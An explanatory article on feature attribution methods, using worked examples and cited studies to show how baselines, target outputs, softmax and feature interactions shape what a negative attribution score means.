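# What negative evidence in feature attribution does and does not tell us about model reasoning

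## What is a negative attribution, and how is it computed?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. The attribution is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. A lender might use such a method to see which entries in an application affected a credit score, and a doctor might use one to see which regions of a scan affected a diagnosis. Researchers also score the model's internal components in a similar way.

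The arithmetic behind a negative attribution supports a narrower reading than that the model weighed a word and counted it against its answer, and this narrower reading varies somewhat by method. Descriptions of negative scores can still suggest the broader one. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave five language models multiple-choice questions, scored the words of each prompt, and described the words with negative scores as ones that "resist the prediction".

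### The model and the number to explain

Attribution methods treat a model as a function f that takes a list of input features x₁, x₂ and so on (pixels, words, entries in a table) and returns numbers. A classifier returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. A language model returns one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, which makes them positive and sum to one.

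An attribution method explains one number at a time, called the target output, which the analyst chooses. The target is often the logit of the class the model chose, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a class's logit as its standard case. The target can also be the class's probability, which may change the signs of the attributions. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a feature can raise a class's logit and still score negative for its probability.

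Another option is the difference between two logits. *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about sound recordings, uses the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". A negative score there means that a stretch of audio moved the model towards "no", which may be the correct answer. On questions about the order of sounds, the sound being asked about had a net attribution of −0.051 when the models correctly answered "no" and +0.112 when they wrongly answered "yes".

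Whatever the target, the result is a list of signed numbers φ₁, φ₂ and so on, one per feature. For images, analysts usually draw them as a heatmap with red for positive and blue for negative. But saliency maps show only absolute values, and a method called Deep Taylor Decomposition assumes that the input holds no negative evidence (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). A heatmap without blue may therefore reflect the method rather than the model.

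### A linear example

For example, the model f = 2a − 3b has two features and outputs −1 for the input a = 1, b = 1. Dividing this output between the features requires a baseline, a reference input to compare with the actual one. If the baseline is a = 0, b = 0, the baseline output is 0. Moving a from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output, and moving b from 0 to 1 subtracts 3, so the attributions are +2 for a and −3 for b. They sum to −1, the output minus the baseline output.

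The −3 means that b is present with a negative weight, and that the output is 3 lower than it would be if b were zero. The method splits a sum into its terms, and the minus sign gives no further information about how the model "regards" b.

Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, two related methods and the removal of one feature at a time all give the same scores on linear models, given a zero baseline. The methods give different scores on neural networks, which are not linear.

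### Three formulas

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the common methods:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The second factor is the slope of the output as feature i alone changes, measured at the actual input. The calculation treats this slope as if it held all the way from zero, which is correct for a straight line but can be badly wrong for any other function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit for a rise that it alone caused.

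Gradient times input can also get the sign wrong. Let f(x) = 3x − 2x². The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is −1. Gradient times input therefore assigns −1 to a feature that raised the output by 1.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs this by averaging slopes along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

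φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The calculation starts at a baseline, such as an all-black image, and moves all features towards their actual values together, with α, the fraction of the distance covered, running from 0 to 1. The attribution for feature i is the average slope of the model's output with respect to that feature along this path, multiplied by the feature's change from its baseline value. For f = 3x − 2x², as x goes from 0 to 1, the slope falls from 3 to −1 and averages 1, so the attribution is +1, which equals f(1) − f(0). An attribution is negative when the feature increased from its baseline and the average slope was negative, or when the feature decreased and the average slope was positive.

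The method has a property called completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total climb. In practice a computer takes a finite number of steps, typically 20 to 300, so the sum is approximate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) recommends completeness as a check. If the scores miss the total by much, the computation needs more steps.

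Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Sarpong and Commey show that any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same sum, but each feature's share depends on the path. A correct sum therefore does not guarantee the sign of any one score. Negative scores can also be large when the model is confident, provided that positive scores elsewhere outweigh them.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of SHAP, a widely used attribution method. With d features the formula is:

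φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The factorials give the probability that, in a random ordering of all the features, exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when i is added, taken over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. A negative value means that adding i lowered the output on average, though it may have raised the output in some orders.

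The order in which features are switched from baseline to input can affect how much each one adds. Let f = x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The first feature switched adds nothing and the second adds 1, so Shapley values, which average over both orders, give each feature ½. Integrated gradients gives the same result here, but not always. If f is the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

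Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ᵈ sets of features, which is infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software estimates them from samples. The analyst must also choose what to substitute for an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee's version averages over the data. For a linear model with independent features, the score is then the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, so choosing a different reference can reverse the sign.

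### Slopes and differences

A minus sign on a slope and a minus sign on a difference from a baseline are separate claims. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, call methods of the slope type local and the others baseline-oriented. The plain gradient is local: a negative value means that a small increase in the feature would lower the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are baseline-oriented: a negative value means that the feature, by standing at its actual value and not at the reference value, lowered the output. (Ancona and colleagues use "global" for the latter, a word that others reserve for explanations of a model's behaviour over all inputs.)

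If b = −1 in the earlier example, f = 2a − 3b, then b's slope and its contribution have opposite signs, and both are correct. The slope is still −3 because increasing b would still lower the output, while the contribution is now +3 relative to a baseline of zero.

A feature's gradient and its contribution can also differ in size. Ancona and colleagues imagine a forecast of capital equal to 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The slope is almost ten times larger for the second investment, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, but the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also found in experiments that plain gradients measured how sensitive a prediction was to each feature but failed to recover how much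 each had contributed.

Gradient times input combines the two approaches: it estimates the difference from a zero baseline using only the local slope, which is why it gave the wrong answer on the curve above.

### Ablation and its sign

A more direct approach is to remove something and run the model again. For an input feature, this means replacing its value, often with zero. Inside a model, ablation means removing the contribution of a component, such as a single unit, an attention head (a part that carries information from one position in the text to another) or a whole layer. The score is the output before removal minus the output after it, so a component that was raising the output gets a positive score and one that was lowering it gets a negative score. In the linear example, removing b raises the output from −1 to 2, so its score is −1 − 2 = −3, which matches the attribution.

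Some work subtracts in the opposite order. The "Prediction Change" that Iselborn and colleagues use is the score after removal minus the score before, so a helpful feature gets a negative number. Other work doesn't use the sign. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) counts a neuron as causally important if removing it significantly harms performance, so a component that lowers the answer's score would never count as important.

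Removing a component also requires choosing what to put in its place. Zero is the simple choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Alternatives include the component's average output over some set of inputs (mean ablation) and its output on a different input (resample ablation). The choice sometimes makes little difference. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to a small language model's predictions, and the share of predictions that changed differed by no more than seven percentage points across the three replacements.

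Inside a network, ablation and attribution can give different numbers for the same component. A component's direct contribution to a logit is its activation times how strongly its output points in that logit's direction. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ablation also removes the component's effect on every later layer, which changes what those layers compute. When Oskin removed the top contributors, the target logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

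*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of nonlinearity. In the linear versions of its model, attributed and actual changes agreed to numerical precision. With one nonlinear block added, the rank correlation between them fell to 0.77–0.82, and the median contribution was off by 43 to 48 percent. These tests covered the largest contributions to the target, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of small or negative scores.

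### Three things that go by the name of negative evidence

A negative attribution, in the sense used so far, is a score for a feature that is present and lowers the target output. Such scores are common. Nguyen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to 2.44 million tokens and found that about half scored below zero. The largest negative scores went overwhelmingly to punctuation and function words like "the" and "of", and no meaningful keyword from the questions was among the top 25 for any model. A negative score on a full stop is hard to interpret as evidence against a particular answer. Oskin scored internal components and found that, across 18 language models, contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

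In encoded absence, by contrast, the absence of a concept raises the activity of some unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define it by intervention. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input would make the unit less active. Their example is an image classifier whose score for "Irish setter" is higher when the snouts of other breeds are absent. The mechanism needs only a negative weight from a snout detector and some other source of activation that keeps the unit on when no such snout is there.

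In the linear model, when a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 2, which is 3 more than it would be if b were present. But with a zero baseline, b gets a score of 0 because its value equals the baseline. An attribution map of a setter photograph likewise has no location for a score for a snout that is not in the picture.

Inhibition is a relation in which more of one thing produces less of another. One internal component can inhibit another regardless of which target output the analyst picks, and the sign of this relation need not match the sign of the final effect. A component's influence on an output is the sum of its effects along all the routes between them. The effect along each route is the product of the link strengths, so two negative links in a row have a positive effect. For example, if component u lowers v, and v lowers the logit for "Paris", then increasing u raises that logit along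 this route. Inhibition is called suppression when its end effect is to lower the logit of a particular word, as with certain attention heads in language models.

Whether a component inhibits can also depend on the text. The model in *Differential Backpack Language Models* stores several "sense" vectors for each word and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Standard softmax weights cannot be negative, but this model's weights can, and 45 percent of the total weight was negative. Every sense took both signs depending on context, with the negative share ranging from 26 to 61 percent across senses.

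## Why can the sign flip when the baseline or the target output changes?

For the model f = 2x and an input of x = 40, the feature's attribution is 2 × (40 − 30) = +20 against a baseline of 30, and 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 against a baseline of 50. If x were a loan applicant's income in thousands of dollars, 30 might be typical of the applicants a lender refuses and 50 of those it accepts. Both attributions would then be correct, because an income of 40 is high for a refused applicant and low for an accepted one.

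The choice of target output can also flip a sign. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method involves such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them along with the scores. The choices are easy to overlook because software often supplies a default, such as an all-zeros baseline.

### What counts as an absent feature

A baseline is supposed to represent the absence of the features, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so another value has to replace it. The meaning of a negative attribution depends on the replacement.

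For an image, the all-zeros baseline is usually a black picture. A negative score then means that the pixel lowered the output by being as bright as it is instead of black. A black pixel always scores zero, however steep the slope, because its difference from the baseline is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the whale's black parts get no credit for the label "killer whale". Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour, so a white baseline would give the whale's white parts no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues accepted this because they treat a feature at its baseline value as missing, and think a missing feature should get no credit. That is reasonable when black means that nothing is there, which is not the case for the black parts of a killer whale.

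In tabular data, zero often has a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero would get an attribution of zero for it, although that level would be fatal. The sign can also mislead if a patient's level is dangerously low but above zero. That level gets a negative score against a baseline of zero, because it reduces the predicted risk, but a positive score against a healthy baseline, because it increases the risk.

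The mean baseline replaces each feature with its average over the data, so a feature counts as absent when it has its average value. If the model gives a feature a positive weight, a negative attribution means only that this input's value is below average. The average may also be a value that no real input has. For example, if 30 percent of applicants own a home, the baseline sets home ownership to 0.3, although every applicant has a value of either 0 or 1.

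A blurred copy of the image, used as the baseline, keeps the broad areas of colour and removes the detail. A negative score then means the detail at that pixel lowered the output compared with the blurred version. Pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred, so their scores are close to zero, and edges and textures dominate the map. Another proposed baseline gives every pixel the permitted value farthest from its actual one. No pixel then matches its baseline, but the result resembles a photographic negative, which still holds a lot of information about the original and is hard to describe as absence.

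Analysts can also draw baselines at random. If every pixel of the baseline is noise, a few will land near their actual values by chance and get scores near zero, so it is better to average the attributions over many draws. When the noise is centred on the image, a negative score means that jittering the pixel would tend to raise the output. For a linear model, the average score is zero for every pixel because the upward and downward jitters cancel. A more common choice, called expected gradients, is to draw whole images from the training data. A negative score then means that the pixel's actual value gave a lower output, on average, than its values in other images. Averaging over real images avoids favouring one colour, but it takes more samples before the scores add up to the right total.

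Sampled baselines also require a choice about whether the replacement values should fit the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional version, which draws replacements without regard to the rest of the input, from a conditional version, which draws only values that are plausible given the rest. The two agree only if the features are independent of one another. Suppose f = x₁, so that the model ignores x₂, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the interventional Shapley values are +1 and 0. In the conditional version, knowing only that x₂ = −1 lowers the expected value of x₁, and so of the output, from 0 to −0.8. Knowing x₂ when x₁ is already known changes nothing. The average of these two effects is −0.4, so x₂ gets a negative attribution even though the model does not use it.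 The score reflects what can be inferred about the output from x₂, not anything the model does with x₂.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel, so software often replaces a missing word with another word. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives an example in which this reverses a word's apparent role. BERT, a 2018 language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu tested rankings suggested by language researchers to get a reference ranking, in which "plot" supported that label more than any word except "confusing". Shapley values also require comparisons in which other words are missing. When "brief" replaced "confusing", the probability of the negative label was 0.03 with "plot" and 0.51 with "practice" in its place. With "vague" at the end instead, the probability was 0.71 with "plot" and 0.82 with "script".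 Both comparisons make "plot" look like evidence against the negative label.

Lu's explanation is that the substitutes carry information of their own. "Practice" pointed more strongly towards a negative review than "plot" did. Lu therefore proposes giving more weight to substitutes that leave the model uncertain about the label. The ideal substitute would satisfy p(y | x′) = p(y), meaning that seeing the word x′ does not change the probability of the label y. The original minus signs were correct as comparisons between "plot" and "practice" or "script", and they mislead only if a reader takes them as comparisons between "plot" and no word at all.

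The baseline can also be deliberately chosen from a contrasting class. For a refused loan applicant, it could be an accepted applicant who is similar in most respects. Treating a feature as absent then means giving it the accepted applicant's value, so features that the two share get a score of zero. If the target output is the score for acceptance, a negative score marks a respect in which the refused applicant compares badly with this accepted one, which is often what the applicant wants to know. But if the baseline were a different accepted applicant, with a lower income and less debt than the refused one, the refused applicant's income could get a positive score and their debt a negative one.

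### Baselines on the decision boundary

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the choice less arbitrary for classifiers with two classes. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and should resemble the model's training data. It should also be the closest such point to the input. If the baseline is far away, the straight path from it to the input may cross the boundary in several places, and integrated gradients then adds up slopes from parts of the boundary that have little to do with this input.

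The search for boundary points starts from an input and checks which class the model gives the lower probability. It picks a random example of that class and moves towards it, taking bigger steps the further the probability is from 0.5. It repeats these steps until the probability is close enough to 0.5. The analyst runs the search many times and uses the nearest boundary point found.

Morasso and colleagues tried this with integrated gradients on synthetic data, from two-feature datasets to simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative. In the cases they present, a baseline at the nearest point on the boundary gave only positive scores. A baseline outside the data, or at a distant point on the boundary, gave both positive and negative scores.

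The linear model f = 2a − 3b shows where the all-positive pattern comes from and why the negative scores need not be errors. Suppose the model chooses one class when f is above 0 and the other when it is below. The input a = 3, b = 1 gives f = 3. With a baseline of a = 0, b = 0, the attributions are +6 for a and −3 for b. The nearest point on the boundary is about a = 2.54, b = 1.69, and with this baseline the attributions are about +0.92 and +2.08. Both baselines are neutral, since f is exactly 0 at each. The sign of b's attribution changes because b is higher in the input than in the first baseline, which lowers f, but lower than in the second, which raises f.

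For any linear model with weights wᵢ, the nearest boundary point gives

φᵢ = f(x) × wᵢ² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

and since squares are never negative, every attribution has the same sign as the output. The shortest route from the boundary changes each feature in whichever direction favours the predicted class, so no feature can count against it. The absence of negative scores is thus a result of how the analyst chose the baseline, whatever opposing evidence the input contains.

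This matters for the medical uses that Morasso and colleagues have in mind. For example, they want to know whether a larger hippocampus moves a scan towards "healthy" or towards "Alzheimer's disease". An all-positive list does not show this, so they recommend examining each feature's difference from the baseline and its average slope separately. For b in the example above, the difference is −0.69 and the average slope is −3, and the slope shows which way a larger value moves the output. The guidelines are a sensible way of explaining why an input fell on one side of a boundary and not the other, but the evidence for them so far comes from synthetic data and a single attribution method.

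### How much the baseline changes the scores

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much the baseline affects attribution quality, using 500 photographs from ImageNet and an image classifier called ResNet18. Their measure, DiffID, combines two tests that track the model's confidence. One adds pixels to an image in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and the other removes pixels in the same order. DiffID is the first test's result minus the second's, so it is high when the top-scoring pixels alone restore the model's confidence and removing them sharply lowers it.

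| Method | Black baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The DiffID score of standard integrated gradients nearly doubled when a blurred image replaced the black one as the baseline. The other two methods also start from a baseline but take different paths to the input. The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and the spectral version, which Kim and colleagues devised, brings in the broad structure of the image before its fine detail. The standard version did best with a blurred baseline, the guided one with mean colour and the spectral one with black, so no single baseline was best for all three methods, even with the same classifier and set of images.

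These figures do not count sign flips, because DiffID depends on the order of the scores, and a new baseline can reorder pixels without changing any signs. The way a test removes pixels may also favour a matching baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared several baselines on 1,000 images without naming a best one, and a blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A user can check how often a realistic change of baseline reverses the sign of a pixel's or word's score by computing the scores twice, once with each baseline.

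### A higher logit with a lower probability

Now keep the baseline fixed and change the number to explain. Suppose that without some feature, classes A and B both have a logit of 0, and so a probability of 0.50 each. The feature adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The probability of A becomes

e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27

The feature has an attribution of +1 for A's logit but −0.23 for A's probability. Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so a class's probability can fall even as its logit rises, if a rival's logit rises more.

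Cai and colleagues call a feature like this a "weak positive contributor" and prove when it occurs. Let ξ_A be the amount that the feature adds to A's logit and ξ_k the amount that it adds to the logit of another class k. Let p_A and p_k be the probabilities without the feature. The feature raises A's logit but lowers A's probability if

1 < exp(ξ_A) < Σ [p_k / (1 − p_A)] × exp(ξ_k)

where the sum runs over all classes other than A. The right-hand side is an average of the feature's exponentiated effects on the rival classes, in which each rival counts according to its share of the probability that A does not have. In the example B is the only rival, and the condition reads 1 < 2.72 < 7.39.

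Adding the feature multiplies the probability p_k of each class k by exp(ξ_k), and softmax then divides by the new total, Σ p_k exp(ξ_k), taken over all classes including A. The probability of A therefore falls if exp(ξ_A) is smaller than that total. Subtracting A's own term, p_A exp(ξ_A), from both sides and dividing by 1 − p_A gives the condition.

The same additions to the logits can raise or lower A's probability, because the rival classes are weighted by their probabilities. If we add a third class, C, with a logit of 3 that the feature doesn't change, then without the feature A and B each have a probability of 0.045 and C has the rest. The feature raises A's logit to 1 and B's to 2, which doubles A's probability to 0.090. B's logit still rises more than A's, but B had little probability to begin with, and the probability that A and B gain comes from C. The sign of A's attribution on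 the probability scale therefore depends on what the model would have predicted without the feature, as well as on what the feature adds.

A feature can also have a negative score for a class's logit while making that class more likely. If the feature subtracts 1 from A's logit and 2 from B's, and both start at 0, A's logit falls but its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

Cai and colleagues use the theorem to account for heatmaps in which parts of the correct object are blue. Blue patches on a dog may raise the logit for the right breed but raise the logits of other breeds more, so they don't necessarily mean that the method has failed or that the model treats part of the dog as un-doglike. Negative scores of this kind indicate a competing answer that shares some of the evidence. In one of their examples, the negative pixels of a handwritten "7" formed a "1", and in another, those of a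 "9" formed a "4".

The theorem compares the complete input with the same input minus one feature, and it assumes that the feature can be perfectly removed. It applies to the true effect of that removal, regardless of the attribution method used to estimate it. Shapley values and integrated gradients average over many intermediate inputs, so their sign may differ from that of this single comparison.

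### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Averaging is also why a feature can have different signs on the probability and log-odds scales, even though the two always rise and fall together. With two classes, the log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. This equals the difference between the two logits.

That is true for a single comparison, but it can fail for an average of several. Imagine a credit model with one feature and three applicants, whose log-odds of repaying are −3, 1 and 6. Their probabilities of repaying are 0.05, 0.73 and 0.998. The feature's Shapley value for the middle applicant is the model's output for that applicant minus the average output, which is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33 on the log-odds scale and 0.73 − 0.59 = +0.14 on the probability scale. The middle applicant is better than the worst and worse than the best on both scales, but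 the relative sizes of the gaps change. In log-odds, the gap to the best applicant is 5 and the gap to the worst is 4. In probability, the gap to the best is only 0.27, because probabilities near 1 have little room to rise, and the gap to the worst is 0.68.

In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), Kumar and Chandran measured how often such disagreements occur. They simulated models with two independent, normally distributed features, and added a third kind of output, the decision, which is 1 if the probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They simulated a million inputs for each setting. The table gives the share of inputs with a sign disagreement when the average log-odds were 0. The spread is the standard deviation each feature contributes to the log-odds.

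| Spread from each feature | Log-odds vs probability | Probability vs decision | Log-odds vs decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |

When the spread is tiny, all probabilities lie on a short, nearly straight piece of the curve, so log-odds and probability agree. When the spread is huge, almost all probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the probability behaves like a decision. In the middle row, which is the most realistic, all three scales disagree on a noticeable share of inputs. Raising the average log-odds from 0 to 1, as in a population where one class is more common, increased the disagreement between log-odds and probability from 6.45 to 10.71 percent.

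Kumar and Chandran trace the disagreements to uncertainty. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on its weight and its distance from the mean, so a feature exactly at its mean scores 0. On the probability and decision scales, learning a feature's value also removes the uncertainty about that feature, which affects its score. If the average log-odds are positive, unusually low values lower the probability more than unusually high values raise it, so ruling both out raises the expected probability. A feature at its mean therefore gets a positive score. A feature slightly below its mean can get a negative score for the log-odds and a positive score for the probability and the decision.

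On the decision scale, a tiny change in the input near the cut-off can switch the output from 0 to 1 and make the attributions jump. Two almost identical loan applicants, one just accepted and one just refused, can therefore get quite different explanations. The percentages come from simulations of very simple models, so they are weak evidence of how often signs disagree in a large network. But signs can already disagree with two independent features and a standard formula, so there is no reason to expect a more complicated model to make them agree.

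### Why this word rather than that one?

Everyday explanations often say why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a doctor diagnosed flu rather than a cold. Contrastive attribution applies the same idea to the target output. It explains the difference between two logits, z_A − z_B, instead of z_A alone, where B is the alternative to A, or foil.

Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig developed this approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each token's score reflects its part of speech, number, tense and meaning all at once. A well-chosen foil isolates the evidence for one of these properties, which an ordinary attribution would mix with the rest. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", contrasting "are" with "is" removes most of what the two verbs share and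 leaves the difference between singular and plural. On the models of the time, Yin and Neubig found that contrastive explanations matched known grammatical evidence better than ordinary ones and helped people predict which of two words a model would prefer. *TRACE* used the same type of contrast for questions about sound recordings, subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes".

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all have a convenient property here. With the same baseline, the attribution for a difference is the difference of the attributions:

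φᵢ(z_A − z_B) = φᵢ(z_A) − φᵢ(z_B)

A negative contrastive score means that feature i favoured B over A, but not necessarily that it lowered A. In the earlier example, the feature added 1 to A and 2 to B, so its contrastive score is 1 − 2 = −1 even though it raised both. Similarly, if "cabinet" gets a negative score for "are" over "is", it may have made both verbs more likely but "is" by more, made both less likely but "are" by more, or made "is" more likely and "are" less likely. Reporting the two separate attributions as well as their difference would distinguish these cases.

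The sign also depends on the foil. The same feature scores −1 for A over B but +1 for A over C, the third class, whose score it doesn't change. Swapping A and B reverses every sign in the explanation. In a contrastive explanation, "evidence against A" is therefore incomplete without the foil.

### Which output should an analyst explain?

Logits have the advantage of keeping the evidence for each class separate. When a feature raises another class's logit, this does not lower the logit for the class of interest, and a feature can get a positive score for several classes at once. This suits questions like "does the model treat this patch as dog-like?" Logits are also sums of contributions from the network's last layer, so they are easier to divide among internal components.

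The main objection is that the level of a single logit is arbitrary. Adding the same number to all logits leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A second model could subtract B's logit from both of the first model's logits. Its logits would be z_A − z_B and 0, and it would give the same probabilities as the first model on every input. But the feature that added 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's in the first model would now add −1 to A's and nothing to B's. The feature would therefore have opposite signs for the same class in two models with identical predictions, so those predictions can't determine which sign is right.

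Probabilities avoid this, and they are usually what the user sees or acts on. Kim and colleagues explain the class's probability, as the original version of integrated gradients does. When they explained the logit instead, their spectral method scored worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and its DiffID fell by an average of 0.129 from about 0.40. This is weaker evidence for using probabilities than it appears, because DiffID tracks the model's confidence, which is also what attributions for the probability explain.

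Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so strong evidence can get a tiny score when the model is already confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.99 only to 0.996. Kim and colleagues cite flattening as a problem for logits, whose slopes can also shrink or become unstable, so both measures have this drawback to some extent.

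The difference between two logits doesn't depend on their arbitrary overall level and isn't compressed by softmax, so it is a useful target when there is an obvious pair of answers to compare. Without such a pair, it can leave out the most important competing answer. In the three-class example, the feature scored −1 for A over B but doubled A's probability, because A and B both gained at the expense of C. In a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a comparison with a single foil leaves out nearly all the competing tokens.

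Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people use, such as the probability of default when a bank estimates its expected losses, or the decision when it accepts or refuses applicants. A feature could then have a negative score in the bank's risk report and a positive one in an applicant's refusal letter, even though both scores came from the same model and data.

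## Does a negative score mean that removing the feature would raise the output?

In a linear model, a negative attribution correctly predicts that removing the feature will raise the output. People often read negative scores this way, but in other models the prediction can be wrong. This applies whether "removing" the feature means setting it to its baseline value and leaving the rest of the input alone, moving it a small step towards the baseline, or changing it along with other features. When several features change together, the prediction covers only that feature's part in the change.

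Let f(x) = x² − 2x, with an input of 1.5 and a baseline of 0. The output is −0.75 and the baseline output is 0, so the attribution is −0.75. Setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.75, but reducing x slightly lowers the output despite the negative score, because the slope, 2x − 2, is +1 at x = 1.5. The output falls to −0.84 at x = 1.4 and −1 at x = 1, and reducing x further raises it above −0.75 only once x is below 0.5.

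If a model has only one feature, completeness ensures that the sign of the feature's score always shows whether moving it all the way to the baseline would raise or lower the output. The sign can be wrong even for this full move when there are two or more features.

### Features that interact

Let f = a + b − 3ab, with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. Each feature on its own raises the output from 0 to 1, but the two together lower it to −1. Feature a adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. The same goes for b, and integrated gradients gives the same two scores. The function −2a − 2b + 3ab also has an output of −1 at this input and a score of −0.5 for each feature, but it responds differently when a feature is removed:

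| | a + b − 3ab | −2a − 2b + 3ab |
|---|---|---|
| Output at a = b = 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each feature | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in output on removing a | +2 | −1 |
| Further change on then removing b | −1 | +2 |
| Change on removing both | +1 | +1 |

Removing a raises the output of the first function, as you would expect from its negative score, but by four times the size of that score. In the second function, removing a lowers the output. The scores don't distinguish the two cases. Completeness guarantees only the result in the last row. Because the scores sum to −1, removing both features raises the output by 1.

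The scores don't show this difference because each one combines a feature's own effect with a share of the interaction. In the first function, a and b each contribute +1 on their own, and the interaction contributes −3. Shapley values split the interaction equally, so each feature scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In the second function, the features contribute −2 each and the interaction contributes +3, so each feature again scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), a method for explaining the change in output between two inputs, reports interactions separately from the features' own effects, which would distinguish the two functions.

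*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) gives an example of the reverse case, where a feature has a positive score but removing it raises the output. The paper studies networks of arguments that support or attack one another, and scores how much one argument adds to the difference in strength between two others. In one network, an argument's gradient score and Shapley score were both +1/8, but removing the argument increased the difference from 11/32 to 3/8. The gradient score always gives the right direction for a small enough change in an argument's initial strength. Shapley scores and removal-based scores can give the wrong direction even for changes that small.

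### The impossibility theorems

These examples are small and hand-made, so they could be exceptions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem is general for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

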